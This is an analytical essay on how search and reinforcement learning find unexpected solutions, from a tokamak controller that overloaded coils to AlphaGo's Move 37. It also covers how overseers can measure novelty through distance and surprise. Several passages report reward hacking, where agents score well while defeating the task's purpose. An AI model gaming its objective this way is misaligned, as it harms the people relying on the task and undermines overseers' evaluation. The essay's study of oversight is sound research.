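# How novel solutions from search and reinforcement learning challenge human oversight

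## Search, reinforcement learning and the work of an overseer

Search algorithms and reinforcement learning are two families of methods that computers use to find solutions by trial and error. A person defines success, usually as a number to maximize, and the program tries candidates and keeps what scores well. Engineers and scientists use these methods to design circuits, control robots, play games and look for mathematical constructions. Because the person specifies the goal but not how to reach it, the program sometimes finds a solution that nobody involved had thought of. Some of these solutions are discoveries, while others score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Both kinds go to an overseer, the person or group that sets the system's task, judges its solutions and can stop or correct it.

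One example comes from nuclear fusion research, where a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel called a tokamak holds a plasma of hydrogen hotter than the core of the Sun. Magnetic coils around the vessel keep the plasma away from the walls. Because the plasma is unstable, a control system has to adjust the coil voltages thousands of times per second (DeepMind, 2022). DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, whose physicists had spent years refining the controllers for their tokamak, TCV. Engineers usually compute coil currents in advance, then build separate feedback loops for the plasma's height, radial position and current, designed not to interfere with one another. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these loops with a single neural network that read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages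 of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

In a 2023 podcast interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, described an early success. The controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it did so by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid that something would eventually break. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

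Degrave and colleagues do not describe this episode in their paper. Their closest remark is that the learned controllers drive the plasma current with a varying mixture of two groups of coils, whereas existing designs usually keep the groups strictly separate. The mechanical part of the story therefore relies on Riedmiller's recollection.

The physicists, who knew the existing controllers best, thought the solution was new. It scored well, but it was not a good solution for the people who had to keep the machine intact. It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen it. The physicists were very surprised that the strategy worked at all, yet they already knew that loading those coils was a bad idea. Nobody seems to have asked them beforehand whether to let the controller use the coils; if asked, they would probably have said no.

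### How the two methods find solutions

At its simplest, search is a loop that generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and generates more. The evaluator does the scoring, and it may be a formula, a test, a trained model or a person.

Evolutionary search uses copying, variation and selection, all of which are easy to program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a legged robot. In a similar example, a small walking robot's gait depends on a dozen numbers, and the evaluator, usually called the fitness function in this field, is the distance the robot covers before it falls. A program tries a hundred random settings. Most of the robots topple at once, and the best one shuffles 40 centimetres. The program then copies the best few settings, makes small random changes to the copies, and tests those. One of the new robots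 gets to 55 centimetres.

Reinforcement learning breaks the attempt into moments. At moment *t* the robot is in a state *s*ₜ (its joint angles, tilt and speed) and takes an action *a*ₜ (a push from each motor). It then receives a reward *r*ₜ, say the centimetres it has just moved forward, with 100 subtracted for a fall. The policy is the rule by which the agent, here the robot's control program, chooses its next action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that the agent passes through in one attempt. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

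*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a policy that lunges 30 centimetres and falls at the next moment earns 30 − 99 = −69. A policy that creeps forward 2 centimetres at every moment, indefinitely, earns 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. The creeping policy wins, although nobody ever showed the robot how to creep.

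The tokamak controller learned by the same arithmetic, and Degrave and colleagues also set γ to 0.99. Their agent received about 90 magnetic and current measurements and output 19 voltages. The reward function scored each objective, such as the plasma's current or its outline, from 0 to 1 based on the gap between target and result, then combined the scores into one number. If the agent broke certain limits, the simulation stopped and it received a large negative reward. An attempt lasted up to one simulated second, or 10,000 decisions. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once, training generally took one to three days.

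Neither loop refers to how a person would do the task. A candidate with no human precedent gets the same score as a familiar one that performs equally well. Human knowledge comes in through the evaluator, the simulator and the list of permitted actions. Some systems also start from human examples, but they can still depart from human habits. Diplodocus, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, drew heavily on human play in its training, but Dharna and colleagues report that it still developed strategies that experts regarded as unusually risky.

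Random variation also tends to find different designs from those that seem simple to a human designer. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between sensors and wheels in small robots that had to drive towards a light. In the existing textbook design, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers gently towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops, and some backed into it. Lehman and colleagues explain that a very large share of the possible settings produces spinning, while only a tiny share produces the delicate balance needed for the textbook steering. The spinning robots also kept working at motor speeds where the textbook robot could not correct itself quickly enough, and they got stuck in corners less often.

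### Four tasks of oversight

Overseeing such a system involves four tasks: specifying the objective, anticipating what the system might find, evaluating what it finds, and approving or correcting the result.

Degrave and colleagues argue that a reward function should be minimal, to give the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible, and their results offer some support for this. In one experiment they wanted two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once. They rewarded the agent for holding each droplet's position while the current rose, but left the shapes open. The resulting controller kept both droplets stable for the full 200 milliseconds. In another experiment they asked only for a steady position and current. Without being told to, the agent formed a less elongated plasma, a shape that removes the vertical instability altogether.

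The same freedom allowed controllers that strained the coils. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022), a set of slides on the project, compares two ways of building a controller. In the traditional way, engineers use their knowledge of the machine to break the problem into separate loops, so the design reflects their understanding of what each coil is for. With reinforcement learning, the knowledge is in the simulator and the engineers "just define reward functions", so anything they know but don't include in the simulator or the rewards has no effect on the search. The slides list 18 components from which the team built rewards. These cover the plasma's shape and position, the currents and the voltage limits, but none of them measures mechanical load directly.

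Lehman and colleagues describe a purer example of the same gap, from optics. An evolutionary search for lens systems met every formal requirement and beat the best designs from an earlier optimisation study by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Their explanation is that experts often consider a solution so ridiculous that they never think to exclude it.

The tokamak team tried to anticipate many possible failures. They stopped the simulation when coil currents passed their limits, steered the agent away from conditions in which they knew the simulator was inaccurate, and varied the plasma's properties during training because they could not know the true values in advance. But apparently no one foresaw that the agent would use the wrong coils, perhaps because, as Dharna and colleagues suggest, people tend to leave out limits that seem self-evident to them.

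In evaluation, the overseer checks whether a solution serves its purpose, as distinct from whether it scores well. For the lens, a glance at its thickness is enough. For the tokamak, the score was high and the plasma was visibly stable, so someone could find the fault only by looking at how the coils were behaving and knowing what they could withstand. Felici notes that in a traditional controller each parameter usually has a clear relation to some aspect of performance. The same row of the comparison describes the learned controller as a "black-box agent". An overseer of such an agent has to work backwards from its behaviour.

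An overseer cannot approve voltages one by one at 10,000 decisions a second, so the overseer approves a whole policy before the run and corrects it afterwards. The consequences of a control failure depend on the machine. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by the same collaboration, describes the damaging vertical disruptions that a control system has to prevent. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers carry no guarantee against disruptions. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they call for a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. These safeguards remain relevant because researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to high-performance plasmas on another tokamak, DIII-D, as they report in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma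 with deep reinforcement learning* (2025).

When a solution is unexpected, the overseer has by definition failed to anticipate it. That failure need not do harm, and the team had not asked for the less elongated plasma either. Problems start at evaluation, because the overseer has to judge the solution with tests designed for other solutions and may not know which expert to ask. Approval then suffers too, because it can be no better than the evaluation behind it. Specification can benefit, since the surprise often exposes a gap in the objective that the overseer can then close. The process went fairly well in Lausanne, where people who understood the coils saw what the controller was doing and said so, and retraining the controller was a practical remedy.

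### The documented cases and their limits

Much of the evidence on such surprises comes from two collections of first-hand accounts. Lehman and colleagues gathered 32 anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes inside computers. The anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel that widened the scope to reinforcement learning, language models and automated science. Its 26 accounts represent the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten, including the tokamak case, come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The two collections are not fully independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both.

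Before these collections, most such stories circulated by word of mouth. Researchers tend to treat a surprise of this kind as a nuisance, so they fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the new results. The collections record first-hand accounts from the people who did the work. These are more reliable than word of mouth, and they are good evidence that a given thing can happen, and often of how it happens.

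These anecdotes are poor evidence of how often search and learning systems surprise their creators. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who had told them such stories before. Neither collection would include an experiment that went roughly as expected. There is also a bias in the other direction, because many surprises are presumably fixed as bugs and never reported. Both teams describe surprising behaviour as routine, and as experienced practitioners they may well be right, but they are relying on their impressions because neither team counted how often it occurs.

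Results also look obvious in hindsight, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this when judging experimenters who failed to predict them. The same caution applies to the tokamak, where it is easy to say now that someone should have asked about the coils. To measure how often overseers miss such a question, one would need a record of what they expected before each run, along with the runs that held no surprise, and neither collection contains that.

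## What makes a solution new, and to whom

The physicists in Lausanne called the tokamak controller's strategy new because it differed from those of the controllers they knew. Engineers with other experience might have judged it differently. Whether a solution is new depends on which known solutions it is compared with and who compares them.

Whether a solution is new depends on which differences the observer counts. An observer who records only whether the evolved robots reached the light will find nothing new in them, while one who records their paths will find loops that the textbook design never makes. An observer who logs every motor command to ten decimal places will find almost every run new, which makes the label useless.

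### Producer, history and overseer

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist whose definitions much of computational creativity research has adopted, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. If a student works out Pythagoras' theorem unaided, the result has producer-relative novelty because it is new to the student, but it has no historical novelty because mathematicians have known it for more than two thousand years.

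Oversight also has to account for solutions that are new to the overseer. A solution with no precedent is new to both its producer and the overseer, but a solution can be new to the overseer without being new to its producer or in history. For example, a program may copy a trick from an obscure manual in its training data. An overseer who has never seen the trick has no test ready for it and does not know how it tends to fail.

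Producer-relative novelty is awkward to apply to a program because it is unclear what the program "already had". Graeme Ritchie, a computational creativity researcher, proposed comparing a program's output with its inspiring set, the examples its designers drew on, explicitly or implicitly, when they built it. If the output only repeats the inspiring set, the program has added nothing. For a language model, the inspiring set has to include the training text, which is far too large to list, and arguably also the prompt and any documents the model looks up. Designers also pass on knowledge in other forms, such as a simulator or a well-chosen list of components, so a solution from outside the inspiring set can still depend a good deal on what they knew.

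*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes a "functionalist" view on which an observer can judge novelty, surprise and value from the output alone. This works for historical and overseer-relative novelty but not for producer-relative novelty, because a copied proof can be identical to an independently derived one. The paper partly concedes this when it counts as novel what we reasonably believe to be unconventional for its author.

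### Value, surprise, diversity and randomness

Most patent laws already distinguish some of these ideas. As Franceschelli and Musolesi point out, an invention must be useful, not previously disclosed, and not obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. These conditions correspond roughly to value, novelty and surprise.

Their example of novelty without much value is a chef's new way of cutting carrots that makes no difference to the stew.

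A solution can be historically new but cause little surprise because it is roughly what the researchers were looking for. One example comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs that build mathematical objects. The researchers noticed a symmetry in some of its high-scoring programs and guessed that larger symmetric objects existed. They restricted the search to symmetric objects and, as Dharna and colleagues report, soon found much larger ones.

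Diversity is a property of a collection of solutions, while novelty is a property of a single solution. A program that plays a hundred different standard Go openings has a diverse repertoire with nothing new in it, and one that plays the same unheard-of opening in every game has a novel repertoire with no diversity.

Randomness is the hardest of these to separate from novelty. A television tuned to static shows a new pattern of dots many times a second, but nobody learns anything from them. If we measured novelty by counting unseen patterns, static would score higher than any scientific discovery.

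### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, deal with the static by adding a second condition. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be designs, proofs or successive versions of a policy. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error, or loss, in predicting artefact *T* after seeing the artefacts up to time *t*. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

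E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

where E is the expected value. In words, an observer who stops learning at time *t* always has a less predictable artefact still to come. The system is learnable if, for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

so that a longer history always makes a given artefact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended, for that observer, if it is both novel and learnable.

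In an invented example, a Go player studies the first 10 versions of a program in training, then tries to predict the moves of later ones. The player gets 40% of version 20's moves wrong and 55% of version 40's. After studying every version up to 30, the player tries version 40 again and gets 45% wrong. The program's moves count as novel because the error rises for later versions, and as learnable because studying more versions lowers it.

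Television static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned that every dot is random, the expected prediction error is the same for every future frame. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the error can jump at each switch, but the sequence is not learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Both conditions depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot predict the designs and will never understand them. An aerospace student finds them new and can learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them at once and may find nothing new. Human overseers want to be in the student's position, but with a very capable system they risk being in the mouse's. What an observer can learn also depends on its memory. A person reading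 increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles eventually forgets what a derivative is, and then the article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow. Hughes and colleagues note that an artificial superintelligence with a better memory might still be able to learn from its own output after humans no longer could, and they conclude that the human observer has to take precedence for safety.

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a higher loss means the observer gave the artefact a lower probability, then an open-ended system will always go on to produce something its observer thought less likely, and nobody can vouch in advance for the safety of everything it produces. The paper contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward gives some indication of what the agent will do. The contrast is less sharp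 than the paper suggests, because Hughes and colleagues' leading example of an open-ended system, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, trained on an explicit reward for winning. An observer could predict from that reward that AlphaGo would win more often, but not which moves it would use to win.

The definition is of limited use to overseers because it describes endless sequences, while an overseer usually has only one solution to assess. It also leaves the choice of loss to the observer, so it cannot determine which features matter. The second condition is the useful part, because overseers can apply it to a single solution by asking whether people who have studied that solution can predict or build others like it.

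### Rediscoveries and a disputed discovery

In March 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger, set a program to design quantum optics experiments. The program assembled virtual set-ups at random from components available in the laboratory, and a simulator computed the quantum state each would produce. The program added useful set-ups to its list of components so that it could reuse them. Krenn allowed the program two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Roughly, this means that the two photons always have the same colour, which can be any of three. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, and Krenn took nine dimensions to be the absolute limit.

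A week later the program had found a state with ten. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal emits all the photons or the second does, and the two possibilities are in superposition, so the photons' origin becomes one more property to entangle. Krenn had not known about this technique, and it took him several days of discussion with Zeilinger to work out that it came from a famous experiment by the physicist Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s.

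The technique was therefore new to the program, whose toolbox contained components but no papers, and new to its overseer, but it was more than twenty years old. According to Krenn's account in Dharna and colleagues, nobody had connected Mandel's technique with this kind of entanglement before. Whether the program found something historically new depends on whether "the solution" means the technique or what it achieved. The find was learnable, since Krenn's group generalised it by hand to many other cases. When they counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, a sequence already known in graph theory. They have since used graphs to design further experiments.

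The agents trained with M-FOS, a method published in 2022, missed historical novelty by about a decade. M-FOS trains an agent to influence how its opponent learns in a repeated game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version of that game, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run average scores, for example

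*s*₁ − 1 = 3(*s*₂ − 1)

The first player's gain over mutual defection is three times the opponent's however the opponent plays, which theorists call extortion. The opponent does best by cooperating every time. The first player then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.7 points to the opponent's 1.9.

The M-FOS agents found strategies of this type with no prior knowledge of them, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers had guided the search by building the method to shape opponents, but they had not supplied the strategy. Dharna and colleagues remark that if history had gone slightly differently, this would have counted as a machine-first discovery. The agents would have done the same thing either way, so historical novelty is a poor measure of what a method can do. The rediscovery was also easier to oversee than a first discovery would have been, because theorists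 had already worked out what extortion does to the other player.

AlphaGo Zero produced both kinds of novelty in one training run. DeepMind gave this successor to AlphaGo the rules of Go but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, one of its developers, says that over 40 days of training it found all the *joseki* that humans played, the standard corner sequences refined over many centuries. Later, he says, it began to drop some of them in favour of sequences that humans did not know. Silver was speaking from memory, and "all" may be an overstatement. Still, if a program reaches the experts' answers unaided and then departs from them, its earlier success is some evidence that its search works and a reason to take the departures seriously.

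Professional players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in top competitions. A program that played them today would look conventional, so the reference set used to judge novelty needs a date.

The most recent case is still in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, credits the company's AI model with an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's main component is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team asked Claude, in a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. While reading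 raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a run of evenly spaced repeats beside an unusual enzyme. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for gene editing. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that conventional software for mining sequence databases sorts sequences by predefined features. Its designers therefore decide in advance what can count as new, and the software misses any other unusual features.

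Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that his unpublished work described the same viral signatures. "It is essentially the same finding," he said. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin likewise noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic maintains that Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene beside the enzyme. In September,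 The New York Times reported the company's statement that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that Anthropic's biology team has no access to them.

Both sides could be right. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, but the combination seems to have been new to the published literature. A literature search can establish only that. If Mestre's description of his drafts is accurate, the combination was not new to everyone. Whether it was new to Claude depends on the inspiring set, and outsiders cannot inspect the model's training data or the unpublished dissertation. Claude could plausibly have arrived at the combination independently. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, once proposed a way to study "grokking", the sudden improvement some neural networks show long after they have memorised their training data. Months later a human group published effectively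 the same idea, in more depth. Jeff Clune, who worked on the system, guessed that both had drawn on the same existing knowledge.

### Choosing a reference set

An overseer deciding whether to approve a solution should compare it with the solutions their own tests were built to handle. By that standard, Krenn's ten-dimensional state was new and needed explaining, regardless of what Mandel had done in the 1990s. If a solution is new in this sense, the overseer should then compare it with a wider set of solutions and look for someone who has seen it before. Zeilinger and Krenn found an old experiment that way, and the physicists in Lausanne already knew what those coils could withstand.

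Comparing a solution with the inspiring set is the better way to judge what a system might do next. By this comparison, extortion by M-FOS agents counts as fully new, because the agents found the strategy without anyone supplying it. With language models, the comparison is often impossible to make after the fact. Testers can get cleaner evidence by setting problems whose answers they know were absent from the training data and keeping those answers out of the model's reach.

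Historical novelty is the right standard for patents, publication and scientific credit, provided that whoever claims it gives a date and specifies whether unpublished work counts. But it is a poor guide to risk, because an exploit that engineers documented years ago can do as much damage as an original one if the overseer has never heard of it.

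## Measuring novelty as distance and as improbability

An overseer who has chosen a reference set still has to measure how much a new solution differs from it. Researchers mostly either describe every solution by a few measurements and compute how far the new one lies from the known ones, or build a model of what people usually do and compute how unlikely the new solution is under that model. Both methods produce a number that depends heavily on choices made beforehand.

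### Distance from known behaviour

The best-known distance measure comes from novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised. Ordinary evolutionary search keeps the candidates that score best on the task. Novelty search ignores the task and keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced. It stores past behaviours in an archive and scores a candidate *x* by its mean distance to the *k* nearest of them:

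ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest stored behaviour, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on. The experimenter chooses *k*. The full algorithm also includes the current generation when finding neighbours. A candidate that scores above a threshold joins the archive, so later candidates that behave the same way score lower.

Suppose we describe a two-legged robot's gait by two numbers, the shares of time that its left and right feet touch the ground. The archive holds an even walk at (0.5, 0.5) and two limps at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and *k* is 3. A new gait at (0.5, 0.45) lies 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18 from these, so it scores about 0.11. A gait at (0, 0), in which neither foot ever touches the ground, lies 0.71, 0.72 and 0.72 away and scores about 0.72.

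The second gait is more than six times as novel by this measure. The score does not show what the robot is doing. It might be lying on its back, exploiting a fault in the simulator, or walking well on some other part of its body, as one six-legged robot did without using its feet.

With a larger *k*, solutions in a region keep scoring as novel until several have landed there. Suppose the gait at (0, 0) joins the archive and the next candidate is (0.02, 0), practically a copy. The copy scores 0.02 with *k* = 1, but with *k* = 3 the two next-nearest gaits raise its score to 0.47, still four times the score of the slightly uneven walk.

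A search can reach a goal without measuring progress towards it. In one of Lehman and Stanley's experiments, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When the search rewarded robots for ending up near the exit, it got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which rewarded them for ending up somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40. The walls helped by limiting how many new places a robot could reach. With part of the outer wall removed, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could earn a high score by wandering across the empty ground outside in a slightly different direction from earlier robots.

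### The descriptor decides what counts as new

The pair of foot-contact numbers is a behaviour descriptor, a small set of measured features used to compare solutions. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) explains that descriptors capture how a candidate solves a problem, which is often independent of how well it does so. Someone has to choose the descriptors, and any difference between solutions that the descriptors leave out has no effect on the novelty score.

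For example, a robot that hops on both feet together and spends half its time in the air has the same descriptor, (0.5, 0.5), as a robot that steps from one foot to the other. The distance between them is zero, although anyone watching would see two different gaits. If the experimenter adds a third number, the share of time both feet are down at once, the hopper becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the stepper (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the distance rises to 0.5 even though neither robot has changed.

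When Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptors on the same maze, precision mattered less than distinguishing behaviours that led to different places. Their original descriptor was the position where the robot stopped. Rounding that position to a grid of only 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still usually found the exit. When they used the robot's distance from the exit instead, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the exit, so the search counted their behaviours as the same and discarded routes it needed.

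Descriptors are also the basis of MAP-Elites, an algorithm described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) that keeps a map of solutions. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions of interest, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides those dimensions into a grid of cells and fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks a stored design, makes a slightly altered copy, and measures the copy's performance and descriptor. The copy takes the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the design already there. The result is the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight, including combinations that no one would choose for speed alone.

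If we divide each foot's contact time into five equal intervals, the gaits above fall on a map of 25 cells. The search keeps the gait at (0.5, 0.45) only if it is faster than the even walk, which falls in the same cell. It keeps the gait at (0, 0) however slow it is, because that corner cell is empty. This makes novelty a simple yes-or-no question, but two nearly identical gaits on either side of a cell boundary now count as different. An overseer also can't tell from the map why a cell is empty. Mouret and Clune point out that physics may rule out any such design, or the search may have failed to find one.

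A map like this would help an overseer see what alternatives exist, but only along the chosen dimensions. If a map of tokamak controllers used the plasma's shape and current as its dimensions, a controller that strains the coils and one that doesn't could land in the same cell. The algorithm would then discard the second if it scored slightly lower. To keep both, the physicists in Lausanne would have had to think of coil load in advance and include it as a dimension.

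The descriptor can also fail by including too much. Dharna and colleagues recount how Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game with few natural rewards. To encourage exploration, Whidden kept a store of shrunken screen images. At each step, the program compared the current screen with the stored images. If none was close enough, the agent earned a reward and the new image was added to the store. This is essentially the novelty search score with pixels as the descriptor. It worked well at first, and the agent quickly left its starting room. Then it stopped in a corner of the first town that had animated water, swaying flowers and people walking about. These movements kept combining into screens unlike any in the store, so the agent earned more reward by watching them than by walking to the next town.

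Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold so that small changes on the screen no longer earned a reward, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The repair was easy because anyone could see what the agent was looking at. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that perceived "flowers" instead of pixels would not have got stuck here, but might get stuck on something else at the new level of description. I think this worry applies to distance measures in general, because changing the descriptor removes some meaningless differences and may introduce others.

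### Improbability under a model of human play

The other approach starts from a model that gives a probability to each thing a person might do. If the model gives a solution *x* the probability *p*(*x*), its surprise is

*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*)

in bits. An event that the model regards as certain carries 0 bits, a coin toss carries 1, and every further halving of the probability adds one more.

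The most famous example is Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, played in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of −log₂(1/10,000), or about 13.3 bits.

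With 36 moves already played, about 325 points on the board were free, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked Move 37 about once in 325 tries, an improbability of 8.3 bits. The model's probability that a human would play there was about thirty times lower. The move's high improbability under the model reflects a human habit of avoiding such moves, and it took a program that could act against that habit to discover that the move was good.

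A terrible move, such as a pointless stone in a corner, could also have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and carry the same 13.3 bits. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, recalls that they spent the hour or two after AlphaGo's move unsure how the game would go and trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be. They knew at once that the move was surprising, but they had to watch the game to learn whether it was good.

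The model's date has to be specified, just as a reference set's does. Silver says that the move is now part of Go knowledge. If a model trained on today's games gave it a hypothetical probability of 1 in 50, the move would measure only 5.6 bits. Length also matters, because the bits add up over a sequence. A game of 200 moves, each with a probability of one in four, totals 400 bits even though none of the moves is unusual. Anyone comparing long solutions with short ones has to correct for length, for instance by using the average number of bits per move.

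For language models, the natural comparison is with the base model. Researchers often use a related measure, pass@k, which records whether a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts.

An agent's expectations can also change when it forgets. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) wanted to measure how new each of an agent's attempts was compared with its earlier ones, and they rejected surprise for this reason. Suppose an agent tries an approach at step 2, loses it from its limited working memory, and returns to it at step 6. The approach looks improbable again, although the agent has already tried it. A distance measure with a complete archive would show that the approach was not new.

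The poker program Libratus shows a deeper problem. In 2017 it beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, where players may bet any amount they have. Noam Brown, who led its development, describes its tendency to make "overbets" in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. With $100 in the pot, a human would typically bet $25 to $100, or perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Professionals holding the second-best possible hand would sit for five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing.

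Overbets were rare among experts, but bad players often went all in for no reason, and Brown says many top players long ignored the strategy because they associated it with bad play. The surprise of an overbet therefore depends on whose play the model describes. If overbets made up 1 in 1,000 expert bets and 1 in 20 beginners' bets (again, invented figures), each would carry 10 bits of surprise under a model of experts and 4.3 under a model of beginners. An overseer using the expert model would have flagged Libratus's bet and a beginner's reckless one equally, and with the beginner model might have flagged neither.

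Measuring single bets also misses what was new. According to Brown, overbetting works if a player does it in the right spots and with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs. That balance is a property of the whole policy, so it can't be seen in any single bet. At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals a log of all the cards Libratus had held, which poker players almost never get to see, and they still lost. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

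### Shifts in belief and broken expectations

Bayesian surprise deals with some of this by measuring how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a set of hypotheses *h* and a probability *P*(*h*) for each. After an observation *D*, the probabilities become *P*(*h* | *D*), and the surprise is

*S*(*D*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *D*) × log₂ [*P*(*h* | *D*) / *P*(*h*)]

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the hypotheses. If no belief changes, every ratio is 1 and the total is 0.

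A Go teacher might be 99% sure that shoulder hits on the fifth line are bad and give a 1% chance that they can be good. After watching AlphaGo win with one, the teacher considers both equally likely. The teacher's Bayesian surprise is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 2.3 bits. A frame of television static with 100 dots, each black or white with equal chance, has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and so carries 100 bits of ordinary surprise, but its Bayesian surprise is 0 for a viewer who already knows that the dots are random.

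In principle this would also stop the flower-watching, since an agent that had learned how the flowers moved would gain nothing from seeing more of them, but the agent would need a model good enough to recognise the movement as noise. The measure also works only with hypotheses the observer has already listed. A teacher who gave the second hypothesis a probability of zero would keep it at zero whatever happened on the board. This is a problem for overseers, because the solutions they most need to notice may be the ones they had no hypothesis about.

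*Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (Grace and Maher, 2015) defines unexpectedness as the degree to which something violates an observer's confident predictions. These predictions can come from anywhere, such as trends in the history of a field or relationships between the parts of a design. Distance-based novelty is then a special case of unexpectedness, in which the observer predicts that the field will go on as before. Grace and Maher also report a standing criticism that distance measures overrate the novelty of noise.

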